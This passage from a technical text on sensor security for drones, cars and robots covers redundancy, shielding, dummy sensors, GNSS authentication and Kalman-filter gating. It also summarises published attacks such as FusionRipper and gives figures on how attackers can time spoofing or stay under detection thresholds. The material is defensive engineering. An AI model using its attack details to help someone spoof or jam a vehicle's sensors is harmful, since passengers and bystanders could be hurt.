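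Voting can increase the risk even when the sensors share no weakness. If independent attacks on three sensors each succeed with probability 0.9, at least two succeed with probability 0.972, so the vote fails more often than a single sensor would. Voting reduces the risk only if each attack succeeds less than half the time. Designers learn more from what each attack requires, such as range, equipment and the number of signals sent at once, than from past failure rates.

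### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

In November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan during a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. All seven people on board died. The aeroplane had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Automatic protections use this angle to prevent a stall, in which the wing loses lift because the angle is too steep.

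In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe the investigation by their employer, the BEA, the French accident investigation authority. Three days before the flight, someone had rinsed the aeroplane without covering the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's report, electric heating warmed the outer vanes but not the inside of the sensors.

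The report, which James Albright (2016) quotes at length, gives the frozen readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both plausible for cruise. The sensors froze at almost the same time, and the monitoring system gave no warning. With these two sensors blocked, the protections could not work. The crew began the low-speed check at about 4,000 feet rather than the specified 14,000 and waited for the protections to act. The stall warning sounded instead, and the captain lost control during the recovery.

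The stall warning came at close to the correct angle, so the investigators concluded that the third sensor was working. Its reading triggered the warning but did not keep the protections working. David and Sartorius do not report that the flight computers outvoted this sensor. The accident is therefore good evidence that two sensors can fail together without an alarm, but weaker evidence that a correct sensor was outvoted.

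In November 2014, two faulty sensors outvoted a correct one on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona. According to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*, sensors 1 and 2 froze during the climb and reported 4.5 degrees, above the protection's limit of 4.2, so the protection lowered the nose. The flight computer rejected the correct third sensor's value because its program relied on two similar values. The incident summary *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* adds that the pilots could then fly level only by holding the control stick two-thirds of the way back.

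The majority of sensors also misled people. According to Aviation Safety Network, a maintenance technician on the ground first suggested switching off the unit that processed the third sensor's data, which did not help. The technician later suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off the second unit, the protection stopped acting and they no longer had to hold the stick back.

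On flight 888T, a comparison with a different kind of measurement did reveal the fault. One computer calculated the aeroplane's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. The two weights disagreed, and a message to check the weight appeared on a display. According to the findings Albright quotes, the crew did not notice it.

### Sensors of the same type and of different types

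A second sensor of the same model is easy to integrate and good at catching random faults, such as a broken wire. Its readings are directly comparable with the first sensor's, so the gate can be narrow. On the LandShark vehicle, two working wheel encoders can differ by at most 0.2 mph, while an encoder and the camera can differ by up to 1.1 mph. The gate between the encoder and the camera must be more than five times as wide, so an attacker can falsify a reading by a larger amount without being detected.

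Sensors of different types are also harder to add. A second inertial chip adds almost no weight to a drone, whereas a lidar that checks a camera needs its own mount, data connection and software, and its weight shortens the flight. The designer must also measure the position and angle of each sensor relative to the other. An angle error of 1 degree shifts the measured position of an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres, which the software could wrongly flag as an attack. Khan, Islam and Hasan point out that fusing raw data needs precise calibration and a lot of computing power. Fusing each sensor's finished detections is more modular.

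A sensor that uses a different physical principle protects against attacks that would reach every copy of the same sensor, as long as the two types do not share a power supply, a clock or another entry on the list. A robot can combine both kinds of redundancy by using two identical sensors and one of a different type. If the identical sensors disagree, the third can help show which has failed. If they agree with each other but not with the third, the robot should treat the value as uncertain instead of following the majority.

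One proposal would save weight by putting several transducers with different resonant frequencies inside one inertial sensor. A single tone would disturb one transducer much more than the others, and the sensor could compare their readings before it outputs a value. The manufacturer could align the transducers permanently, which would avoid much of the calibration. However, transducers in one package usually share a supply line, a clock and a mounting point, so interference on the supply line could still reach all of them.

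## Shielding and isolating the sensor

Redundant sensors are independent only if one signal cannot reach them all. A shield can keep the signal away from some of them, and it also protects a sensor that has no backup. Shields usually weaken a signal rather than block it completely, so the attacker has to move closer or transmit more power.

Engineers measure this weakening in decibels (dB). A shield that reduces a signal's amplitude from *A*₁ to *A*₂ has an attenuation of

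20 × log₁₀(*A*₁/*A*₂) dB.

A 20 dB shield cuts the amplitude of the attacker's signal to a tenth. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the attacker needs a hundred times the power to restore the original effect. The attacker can also move closer, because in open air the amplitude of a spreading wave halves each time the distance doubles. With a 20 dB shield, an attack that worked from 10 metres works only from about 1 metre. A 6 dB shield would reduce the 10-metre range to about 5 metres, and a 40 dB shield would reduce it to about 10 centimetres.

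The distance rule is approximate. It fails very close to the transmitter and in rooms where walls reflect the signal. It also does not apply to lasers, because a narrow beam barely weakens over tens of metres.

### Sound and vibration

A hard enclosure reflects much of the sound that hits it, and foam turns some of the sound passing through it into heat. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015) reports ten tests each of a paper box, an acrylic panel, an aluminium plate and foam, placed one at a time between a loudspeaker and a drone gyroscope. The barriers reduced the effect of the sound to 23.78%, 16.25% and 60.49% of its original size on the gyroscope's three axes, or by about 12, 16 and 4 dB. The four materials performed about equally well.

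The same paper cites an earlier thesis's figure of about 120 dB of attenuation for foam one inch thick. That would reduce the amplitude to a millionth of its original value, a far greater reduction than any the researchers measured with their own foam. Part of the difference may come from sound travelling around a barrier that does not seal the sensor in. A designer should measure the finished enclosure instead of relying on a figure for the material.

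A reduction of 4 to 16 dB may not be enough. In the researchers' simulation of the flight software, 37% of the recorded disturbance swung all four motor commands across their full range. The barriers brought two axes below that level but left the third at 60%. The simulation scaled all the axes together, so it does not show whether the third axis alone could bring the drone down. The researchers also calculated that a powerful directional loudspeaker could disturb an unshielded drone from about 38 metres, but they did not test this. By the distance rule, a 12 dB barrier would reduce that to about 9 metres, and a 4 dB barrier to about 23.

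Enclosing the gyroscope also traps heat and can disturb nearby components. Choosing a different sensor avoids both problems, and only seven of the 15 gyroscope models in the study were vulnerable to the sound the researchers used. Manufacturers can also shift a chip's resonant frequency electrically, but the chip still resonates at the new frequency.

A soft mount protects against vibration that travels through the robot's frame. The sensor and its mount behave like a weight on a spring. They follow slow movements, but a fast vibration reverses direction before it can move the weight far. If the mount has a natural frequency of *f*₀ and little damping, the fraction of a faster vibration *f* that reaches the sensor is about

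1 / ((*f*/*f*₀)² − 1).

A mount that resonates at 50 hertz reduces a 500-hertz vibration to about 1% of its strength, a reduction of 40 dB. But it amplifies vibrations near 50 hertz, including the robot's own, delays the sensor's response to rapid turns, and does little against sound that reaches the chip through the air. Where the sensor is mounted also matters. Developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors at certain places on a circuit board gave inaccurate readings because the whole system resonated.

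Sound that passes these barriers can still be filtered electrically, but the filter has to come before the digitiser. Once aliasing has turned a fast vibration into a slow one, software cannot separate it from real motion by frequency. In the earlier example of a 5,000-hertz vibration sampled 100 times a second, every sample falls at the same point in the cycle, so the error is steady.

Randomised sampling, which Xiao and colleagues list among the defences, breaks this pattern. If each sampling moment shifts at random by up to one cycle, or 0.2 milliseconds, the samples fall at different points in the cycle and the steady error becomes noise around zero. The average of 100 samples would typically be off by about 7% of the vibration's amplitude. But collecting those samples takes a second, which is too long for a drone that corrects its attitude hundreds of times a second.

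Most of these measures have to be built in from the start. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Un-Rocking Drones* that shielding, damping, circuit changes and new sampling rates all require hardware modifications, so they cannot be directly applied to existing drones.

### Radio interference

A conductive housing protects the sensor against radio waves. A wave that hits the housing drives currents in the metal, and the field of those currents cancels most of the wave inside. Gaps in the housing let some of the wave through, especially when they are large compared with the wavelength.

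In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used radio signals to inject false sound into webcams and headsets. They then coated the outside of a webcam with a conductive layer, leaving large holes for the lens, two buttons, the microphone and the stand. The coating still weakened the false signal by more than 40 dB, so an attacker would need at least 10,000 times the power. A robot's housing can therefore have openings for lenses and cables and still give useful protection. However, the shielding result covers only one webcam and one attack signal, and the same holes would let in more of a signal with a shorter wavelength.

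The shield also has to cover the component that picks up the interference. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) used radio interference to corrupt the data travelling from a drone's IMU to its flight controller. They wrapped the wires, the sensor and the controller board in aluminium foil in turn to find where the interference entered. The board was acting as the antenna, so wrapping it was an effective defence, and wrapping only the sensor would have left the drone exposed.

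This attack corrupted the gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer readings together. The readings fluctuated wildly and the attacker did not choose their values, so in the terms used here the attack was jamming, not spoofing. The most effective frequency depended on the board and stayed the same when the researchers changed the IMU, so adding a second IMU of a different model to the same board would probably not help.

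Of the two commercial flight controllers in the study, the Pixhawk 4 withstood 47 times as much power as the small hobby boards, and the DJI controller withstood 98 times as much. At the highest power tested, the Pixhawk 4 was vulnerable from half a metre. Jang and colleagues estimate that an attack on it from 100 metres would take about 148 kilowatts, but they did no long-range field tests. If the estimate is right, a 20 dB shield would raise that to nearly 15 megawatts.

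On a drone, metal shielding has several costs:

- **Heat.** The controller board warms up in operation, so the shield cannot enclose it completely.
- **Communication.** Metal can block the radio link to the remote control, so the antenna has to sit outside.
- **Magnetic sensing.** Nearby metal disturbs the magnetometer, which the drone uses as a compass.
- **Price.** Metal costs more than plastic, and most drones have light carbon-fibre cases.

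A certificate of electromagnetic compatibility does not show that a shield is good enough. Xiao and colleagues note that the standard tests cover limited frequency ranges, and an attacker can choose a frequency outside them. The board and wiring usually matter more than the inside of an inertial chip. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because the chip's parts are only micrometres across, too small to pick up ordinary radio waves efficiently.

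### Wiring, power and data links

Long wires make good antennas, so designers keep sensor cables short and surround them with a braided metal shield. The shield should connect to the metal housing all the way around, because a gap at the connector lets interference in.

Differential wiring weakens interference that gets past the shield. The sensor sends its signal as the voltage difference between two wires that run side by side. Interference raises or lowers both voltages by nearly the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. Foo Kune and colleagues measured a 30 dB reduction in the two-conductor lead of a heart device.

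Subtracting one wire's signal from the other's removes less interference when the interference reaches the two wires at slightly different times. In one open-air test, the two signals were out of step by about a twentieth of a cycle. Subtracting two equal waves with that delay leaves a wave 31% as large as either, a reduction of only 10 dB. Twisting the wires together helps because it exposes both to nearly the same field.

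A low-pass filter blocks frequencies above those the sensor needs. In *Ghost Talk*, a filter that let sound signals through weakened a radio attack on an audio circuit by more than 40 dB. The filter must come before the amplifier, because an overloaded amplifier can turn high-frequency interference into a low-frequency false signal that a later filter would pass.

Foo Kune and colleagues showed the limit of filtering in an experiment with a hospital heart monitor. Fast interference produced more than 10 millivolts on the monitor's leads, about ten times the size of a normal heart signal, but the device filtered it out and nothing appeared on the screen. They then sent a slow signal shaped like a heartbeat from a few centimetres away. The monitor reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute while the simulated patient was in ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening loss of normal rhythm. The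 monitor could not have filtered out this signal without also removing real heartbeats.

Power lines need their own filters, since interference on a shared supply can reach every redundant sensor. A series coil resists rapid changes in current, and a capacitor to ground diverts them before they reach the sensor. Manufacturers can also improve the voltage regulator inside the sensor so that fewer fluctuations pass through. Xiao and colleagues rate this improvement as low in cost, with little effect on normal use, but rate isolation between data lines as high in both cost and maintenance.

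Giving each sensor its own data bus prevents a fault on one bus from blocking the others, but does not help when interference enters through the board where the buses meet, as it did in Jang and colleagues' experiments. An optical fibre picks up no radio interference along its length, but the electronics at each end still need shielding. A checksum, a short code calculated from the data, would let the flight controller detect most corrupted messages, but the controller would then have to fly without the lost readings.

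The wires to the motors need protection too. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) points out that an actuator responds to any signal on its input and cannot check where the signal came from. Interference on the wire to a smart lock's motor could open the door even if every sensor worked correctly.

### Dummy sensors

A dummy sensor measures interference instead of blocking it. It is a copy of the sensor's circuit that does not respond to the quantity the sensor measures, so its output should stay constant. If the output changes, interference has probably entered both circuits.

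Tu, Tida and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Transduction Shield*, after showing that radio interference could mislead a tyre pump's pressure sensor. A pump set to stop at 29.5 pounds per square inch inflated the tyre to 36. For the defence, they paired an electronic force sensor with a dummy that had the same type of amplifier and wires of similar length, and connected both to the same power line. The dummy's sensing element carried no load.

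The software corrects each reading by subtracting the change in the dummy:

*c* = *s* − *p*(*d* − *b*)

Here *s* is the sensor's output, *d* is the dummy's output and *b* is the dummy's normal output. The factor *p* compensates for differences between the two circuits and is normally 1. Suppose the correct output is 2 volts and interference adds 3, so the sensor outputs 5. If the dummy's output rises from its normal 0 volts to 2.7, the corrected output is 2.3 volts, and the error falls from 3 volts to 0.3.

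Tu and colleagues exposed the circuits to a wide range of radio frequencies from 1 metre away. The correction cut the largest error from 10.39 volts to 1.07 volts, about the same reduction in amplitude as a 20 dB shield would give. Detection was reliable at the frequencies that did the most harm but less accurate at those with weaker effects. In a second experiment, with microphones, interference stopped a phone's voice assistant from recognising a spoken command, but the assistant recognised it after the correction.

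How closely the two circuits match limits how much error the method can remove. If the dummy picks up 10% less interference than the sensor, a tenth of the error remains. Reducing the error to a hundredth would require a match within 1%. Tu and colleagues built their circuits by hand, and they expect a better match if a manufacturer puts both into one package. The method also becomes less accurate when interference drives an amplifier to its limit, because the amplifier's output then stops following the interference. The system raises an alarm when this happens because the correction may no longer work properly, though it may still remove part of the error.

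A dummy detects only attacks that affect it in the same way as they affect the sensor. Tu and colleagues did not consider sound or laser attacks. Jang and colleagues say that dummy circuits would not stop their attack, because it corrupts the data after the sensor has digitised it.

Other reference sensors work on a similar principle. Foo Kune and colleagues used a heart device's communication antenna to compare surrounding interference with the level in a quiet room. In open air, pacing failed once the interference reached 2.1 times the quiet level, so an alarm would have to trigger below that. To counter sound attacks, *Rocking Drones* suggests adding a second gyroscope that responds only at the resonant frequency and subtracting its output from the main gyroscope's. A nearby microphone could also detect the sound, but it could not directly supply the gyroscope's correct reading.

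### Light and magnetic fields

An optical filter passes a narrow range of wavelengths and blocks the rest. A visible-light camera can use a filter that blocks infrared, and a lidar can use one that passes little besides its own laser's wavelength. These filters also reduce interference from sunlight. But they slightly dim the light the sensor needs, and a very narrow filter may block laser reflections that arrive at a steep angle.

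A hood around the lens blocks light from outside the camera's field of view. Blocking more directions narrows the view, so the designer has to add cameras to cover the gaps. Neither a hood nor an infrared filter stops a visible laser shining from within the camera's view. Xiao and colleagues found that inexpensive handheld lasers could blind optical sensors from more than 10 metres, although keeping the beam on target at long range often required a fixed mount. Their survey rates optical shielding only in broad categories and gives no attenuation in decibels.

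Some sensors respond to light even though they are not designed to measure it. Lasers have produced false readings in microphones and pressure sensors, and many drones use a pressure sensor to estimate altitude. An opaque cover with a bent air channel lets pressure changes through but blocks a direct beam. Open-cell foam over the sensor works in a similar way and also shields it from propeller gusts. However, thick or dirty foam can slow the sensor's response.

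Aluminium does little to block a steady magnetic field. Iron-nickel alloys work better because they draw the field into the metal and around the sensor. They suit a motor's position sensor, since one housing can enclose both the sensor and the magnet it measures. The same housing would make a compass useless because it would shield the compass from the Earth's field.

Distance is often the best protection for a compass. The field of a small magnet falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance reduces the field to an eighth, a drop of 18 dB. Some drones therefore carry the compass on a short mast, away from motors and power cables. The mast adds weight and can break in a crash.

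Distance cannot protect a magnetic tactile sensor, because the sensor has to touch the object it measures. A layer of iron-nickel alloy in the fingertip might weaken the magnetic field of a tag on the object. But the layer would also distort the field of the sensor's own magnet, so the sensor would need recalibration, and it could stiffen the soft surface, which might make the sensor respond less to light contact. For this sensor, the comparison with motor current described earlier looks more practical than a shield.

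### Antennas for satellite signals

A GNSS antenna needs a clear view of the sky, but a metal plate beneath it weakens signals from below, where an attacker on the ground is likely to be if the robot is a drone. When the drone tilts, the plate tilts too, which changes the directions it shields. The plate protects a car less because a roadside attacker may be level with the antenna or above it. Blocking signals from low angles also blocks satellites near the horizon, which can make the position less accurate, particularly between tall buildings.

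An antenna with several elements can suppress a particular direction. A signal that arrives at an angle reaches one element slightly before the next. If two elements are a distance *d* apart, the resulting phase difference, in radians, is

2π*d* sin *θ* / *λ*,

where *θ* is the angle from straight overhead and *λ* is the wavelength. The main civilian GPS signal has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, so the elements might be 9.5 centimetres apart. A signal from 30 degrees off the vertical then reaches the second element a quarter of a cycle late. The receiver can shift one element's signal by that amount and subtract it from the other, which cancels everything from that direction.

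An array of *N* elements can cancel signals from up to *N* − 1 directions in this way. A four-element array could suppress three transmitters, but it would also lose any real satellite in those directions. The spacing between elements makes such an array too large for many small drones.

The phase differences can also reveal spoofing. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so each signal has its own phase difference. If one transmitter imitates all of them, every false signal arrives from the same direction with the same phase difference. An attacker could place several transmitters at different angles, but these would have to stay synchronised and match the satellites' positions as seen from the robot.

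Manufacturers still treat spoofing as an open problem. In 2026, Aviation Week's *LITEF Develops Resilient Receiver Against GPS Jamming, Spoofing* reported that LITEF was developing technologies to help GPS receivers resist spoofing, and described jamming as the less challenging threat.

### False signals that a shield has to admit

A sensor must let in the signal it measures, so a shield cannot block a good imitation that comes from a direction the sensor has to cover. The remaining defences make the real signal harder to imitate.

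A lidar can make spoofing harder by varying the timing of its pulses. If pulses leave at regular intervals, an attacker can time false returns so that they form a solid surface at a chosen distance. If the lidar shifts each pulse at random by up to a tenth of a microsecond, the same false returns scatter over 15 metres, because light can travel 15 metres and back in that time. Software can then discard many of them as isolated points.

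For further protection, a lidar can code its signal by sending two or more pulses with a secret gap between them and accepting only reflections with the same gap. The extra pulses use energy and time, so the lidar may measure fewer points per second or have a shorter range.

An attacker who detects each pulse and immediately sends back a copy does not need to predict the timing or the code. But the attacker cannot send the copy until the original arrives, so if the attacker's device is 30 metres away and the code is unpredictable, the phantom must appear at least 30 metres away. Coding does not prevent jamming either, because strong light can hide the real reflections.

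In their vehicle survey, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why phantom vehicles have limited effect: newer lidars have protections, an attacker can fake only a small number of points, and the attack can cover only a narrow angle. They do not separate the effects of these, so the survey does not show how much pulse coding contributes.

Challenge-response checks apply the same idea to other active sensors, which measure by sending out a signal. The best-known example is PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), in which the sensor stops transmitting at random moments and checks whether its receiver goes quiet. A signal that continues during the pause cannot be a reflection of the sensor's own. An attacker who notices the pause can stop too, but only after a short delay, so the sensor must sample quickly enough to catch the false signal before it stops. The sensor must also ignore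 late echoes and interference from other robots.

Foo Kune and colleagues proposed a related test for pacemakers. For about 200 milliseconds after a heartbeat, heart tissue cannot contract again. The pacemaker sends a weak pulse during that interval. If it then detects another beat, either the first beat was false or interference is producing the second. They tested the tissue's response on a computer model of the heart.

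Passive sensors, which only receive, need a different method. Tu and colleagues describe a proposal to switch a sensor on and off in a secret pattern. When the sensor is off, its output should be zero, so any other value reveals interference in the wiring. If the sensor is off at random for half the time slots, an attacker who injects a signal into ten slots has about a one in a thousand chance of avoiding all the off slots. However, the robot loses half its measurements. The method also misses a false signal that enters through the sensing element itself, because switching off the sensor removes that signal too.

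Satellite signals can carry cryptographic proof of their origin. Galileo, the European satellite system, adds authentication codes to its civilian navigation data and publishes the key for each code a short time later. The receiver stores the data, waits for the key and checks the code. An attacker cannot calculate a valid code before the key is public. The receiver needs its own roughly correct clock, because otherwise it might accept data forged after the key was published.

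These codes protect the navigation data but not the signal's arrival time, from which the receiver calculates its distance to the satellite. An attacker can receive genuine signals and retransmit them with a delay. The codes remain valid, but a delay of one microsecond makes a satellite appear 300 metres further away. If the attacker delays all the signals equally, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own, along with a slightly wrong time. The robot has to compare the position with readings from its other sensors to detect this attack.

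## Checking satellite position against other sensors

Most self-driving software uses a Kalman filter to compare satellite position with readings from other sensors and to set how far each reading moves the position estimate.

### Predicting, correcting and rejecting

A Kalman filter stores an estimate *x* of the robot's state, such as its position, speed and attitude, and a matrix *P* that describes how uncertain the estimate is. For a single quantity, *P* is the variance, the square of the typical error. Each cycle starts with a prediction:

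*x*⁻ = *F x*

*P*⁻ = *F P F*ᵀ + *Q*

The matrix *F* moves the state forward by one time step, using the acceleration and rate of turn from the IMU. *Q* is the uncertainty that this step adds. The raised minus sign marks a predicted value, and the raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

When a reading *z* arrives, the filter corrects the prediction:

*S* = *H P*⁻ *H*ᵀ + *R*

*K* = *P*⁻ *H*ᵀ *S*⁻¹

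*x* = *x*⁻ + *K*(*z* − *H x*⁻)

*P* = *P*⁻ − *K H P*⁻

The matrix *H* converts the state into the reading the sensor should give, so *z* − *H x*⁻ is the residual, also called the innovation. *R* is the variance of the reading, and *S* is the variance the residual should have when nobody interferes. The gain *K* is the weight given to the reading, which is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the sensor and close to 0 when the prediction is much more certain.

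Before correcting the estimate, many filters apply a chi-squared test as a gate:

*χ*² = (*z* − *H x*⁻)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *H x*⁻)

In one dimension this is the squared residual divided by *S*. The usual threshold is 3.841, or 1.96 squared. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of genuine readings stay below it, and the other 5% trigger false alarms.

The gate widens when the filter is uncertain, because *S* includes the filter's own variance. The table compares two filters that receive the same one-dimensional GNSS reading.

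| | Certain filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter variance *P*⁻ | 0.0025 m² | 0.04 m² |
| GNSS variance *R* | 0.01 m² | 0.01 m² |
| Residual variance *S* | 0.0125 m² | 0.05 m² |
| Gain *K* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest accepted residual, √(3.841 *S*) | 0.22 m | 0.44 m |
| Largest shift of the estimate | 0.04 m | 0.35 m |

The filter with the less certain estimate accepts a residual twice as large and gives it four times the weight, so one false reading can move the estimate eight times as far.

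The formula for the new *P* does not contain the residual, so a false reading that passes the gate reduces the filter's estimated uncertainty just as a true one would. In the uncertain case, the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.008 m² although the estimate is now 0.35 metres wrong. If a correct lidar position with a variance of 0.01 m² arrives immediately afterwards, its residual is 0.35 metres. This exceeds the gate of √(3.841 × 0.018), or about 0.26 metres, so the filter rejects the correct reading.

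### FusionRipper and the take-over effect

In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues showed that this can happen in production software. They studied the filter in Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which combines GNSS positions that arrive once a second, lidar map-matching results five times a second and IMU readings 200 times a second. Its reported error in normal driving is about 5 centimetres. The design is typical, since 14 of the 18 papers on fused positioning they found at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 also used a Kalman filter.

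They first tested how far GNSS spoofing alone could move the position estimate in the worst case. Baidu had released the filter only as a compiled program, so they searched for the worst attacks by trying possible false positions. On a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, with ten false GNSS readings in a row, 71% of even these worst-case attacks moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres. They calculated that a car must deviate by 89.5 centimetres to leave a local road and by 240.5 centimetres to enter the oncoming lane. The first false reading moved the estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and five lidar readings corrected it before the next false reading arrived. On artificial data without sensor noise, every attack moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres.

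But 14% of the attacks on the real recording moved the estimate by more than 2 metres. In these cases the error grew exponentially, until the filter's outlier check rejected the correct lidar positions and the estimate followed the spoofed GNSS receiver. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

Take-overs happened mainly when the filter was already uncertain or when the lidar map-matching reported high uncertainty (odds ratios of about 21 and 12, respectively). Ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map-matching cause these periods of uncertainty, so a designer can make them rarer but cannot eliminate them.

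An attacker outside the car has to infer the filter's uncertainty from how the car moves. In FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker follows the car and keeps the false offset small until the car strays unusually far from the centre of its lane. This suggests that the filter is uncertain, so the attacker then increases the offset. The car moves in the opposite direction to the false offset because its controller steers to correct an error that does not exist.

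The researchers tested FusionRipper on six recordings of real drives, four on local roads and two on highways. An attacker with two minutes forced the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Waiting for the uncertain period mattered most. On the Sunnyvale recording, the full attack forced the car off the road in 98% of attempts, compared with 14.1% for a constant offset and 10.1% for an offset that grew from the start.

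These rates are the best the attack achieved after the researchers tried many settings on each recording, and the best settings differed in all six. A real attacker would have to choose the settings in advance. When the researchers chose the settings on four recordings and tested them on a fifth, the average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%.

The attacker must also know the car's position to within centimetres while driving behind it. Shen and colleagues assumed that another self-driving car could do this, but did not test it on a road. When the position error was three times what they expected, the attack's success rate on the Sunnyvale recording fell to 84.3% for making the car leave the road and 74.2% for making it enter the oncoming lane.

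The researchers inserted false positions into recorded data instead of transmitting radio signals, and in a simulator they made a car running the complete Apollo software hit a barrier and a stop sign. The evidence is strong for Apollo's filter and weaker for other companies' cars, whose software is not public. The attack also worked on two general-purpose robotics filters, but those had natural errors of more than a metre, and even random false positions usually defeated them.

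According to Synced (2021), the researchers informed 29 companies before publication. By January 2021, 17 of them were investigating and one had started working on a fix.

### A retest that takes the car's motion into account

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested FusionRipper again in *The Ghost Navigator*, when Apollo's filter was still in use. They used a fixed setting and assumed large errors in the attacker's tracking. The attack forced the car off the road in 59.5% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in 45.5%. Both rates are well below those of the original study, including its test with tripled errors, although the set-ups were not identical.

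In the retest, Zhang and colleagues also found a better time to attack, which is while the car is accelerating. Shen and colleagues had found no significant link between IMU readings and take-overs, but in Zhang's simulated filter, the weight given to GNSS readings (the gain) rose as the car accelerated. One reason is that acceleration magnifies the effect of errors in the estimated heading. If the heading is 1 degree wrong, a forward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared appears to include a sideways acceleration of 0.035 metres per second squared. The filter becomes less certain of its sideways position, so it gives the next GNSS reading more weight.

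An attack timed to periods of acceleration or steady cruising succeeded in 82% and 73.5% of attempts respectively on the same recording, and the attacker doesn't need to measure the car's position within the lane. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on a real vehicle on a closed road, inserting false positions into the software. They drove at up to 4 metres per second, which is below normal traffic speeds, and the vehicle hit the kerb both when starting from rest and when turning.

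A designer should therefore test the filter while the car starts, turns and accelerates, as well as at constant speed. Zhang and colleagues also suggest raising an alarm when lidar and GNSS disagree, but did not test one. A run of rejected lidar positions deserves attention even if each rejection looks like ordinary noise. The car needs a third source to tell whether the lidar or the GNSS position is false.

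### Comparing the estimate with the lane markings

A camera that sees the lane markings can provide part of that third source. It can measure how far the car is from the centre of its lane, which is the distance FusionRipper has to falsify, but it cannot locate the car on the map. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents a check called LD³, which uses the fused position and a lane map to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre, then compares the result with the camera's measurement.

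LD³ adds up large differences over time with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + |*r*ᵢ| − *b*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the latest difference and *b* is an allowance for normal disagreement. The check raises an alarm when the total *C* passes a threshold. Shen and colleagues set *b* to 0.6 metres and the threshold to 0.1. A steady difference of 0.65 metres adds 0.05 to *C* at each comparison and raises the alarm at the third, while a steady difference of 0.55 metres never raises it.

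LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks applied to recorded drives and raised no false alarms on the same drives without an attack. It detected the attacks at an average error of less than half a metre, before the car touched a lane line. It also made no mistakes on 98 attacked and 98 normal stretches of a night-time drive. The researchers tuned the settings on the 562 attacks, so the night-time result is better evidence that the check works on new data, although they also added those attacks after the drive was recorded.

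The car could still leave its lane after detecting an attack. On one highway recording, when the car braked but kept steering by the fused position, more than 75% of the attacks reached their goal before it stopped. LD³ therefore steers by a combination of the camera and the fused position, giving less weight to whichever shows the larger deviation from the lane centre. With this change, the car stopped within its lane in all 562 tests.

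The researchers also tested LD³ on a full-size vehicle chassis in a car park, where it stopped the chassis close to the lane centre. They took the lane position from the map instead of a camera, so the test shows that the response works at 2 and 4 metres per second but did not measure how well a camera finds the lines.

An attacker who knows LD³ can keep the difference below the alarm level. Shen and colleagues calculated that staying below it would limit the error to 0.7 metres, or to 1.29 metres if the attacker could predict the camera's largest errors. They considered this safe because the attack needed an error of 1.3 metres on the local roads in their data. But their 2020 study put the distance for leaving a narrower local road at 0.895 metres, so an attacker who could predict the camera's largest errors might succeed there without raising an alarm.

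LD³ also has to switch off where there are no lane markings, as at most junctions. This hardly mattered in the FusionRipper data, where only 15 of 1,813 attacks reached their goal on such a stretch, but that figure applies to an attacker who cannot choose when to attack. The attack in *The Ghost Navigator* works well when cars start from rest and turn, as they often do at junctions, and neither group has tested LD³ against it.

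In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a similar comparison between a camera, a high-precision map and GNSS. After an alarm, their software calculates the position from several other sources. They tested it in a simulator and on a public dataset.

### Inertial monitors and slow drift

An inertial monitor compares GNSS with the motion measured by accelerometers and gyroscopes. It needs no map or lane markings, and radio signals at satellite frequencies normally do not affect its sensors. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes two versions for phones. One compares each source's average motion over a chosen period, and the other checks for a change in the distribution of the Kalman filter's residuals.

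Both work best against sudden changes. If a stationary phone's GNSS position jumps 100 metres in a second, its accelerometers should have measured an enormous force if the movement was real. A slow drift is harder to detect because inertial sensors drift too. An accelerometer that is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The monitor has to tolerate errors of that size, so it also tolerates a false GNSS position that drifts away at the same rate.

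A false position that drifts slowly can produce a residual too small for the gate to reject. Suppose it moves away by *v* metres with each reading and the filter's gain stays at *K*. The estimate falls behind until each correction equals *v*, and the residual then levels off at *v*/*K*. With a drift of 1 centimetre per reading and the gain of 0.2 from the table, the residual is 5 centimetres, far below the 22-centimetre gate. At one reading a second, the estimated position would be about 6 metres wrong after ten minutes.

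Averaging makes a steady residual easier to detect. A genuine residual in this example typically varies by 11 centimetres, but the average of 25 residuals varies by only about 2.2 centimetres, so an average of 5 centimetres stands out. The false position has moved about 25 centimetres by then. A drift a quarter as fast leaves a residual a quarter as large, and the monitor needs 16 times as many readings to detect it. In that time the false position moves a metre, four times as far as in the faster attack.

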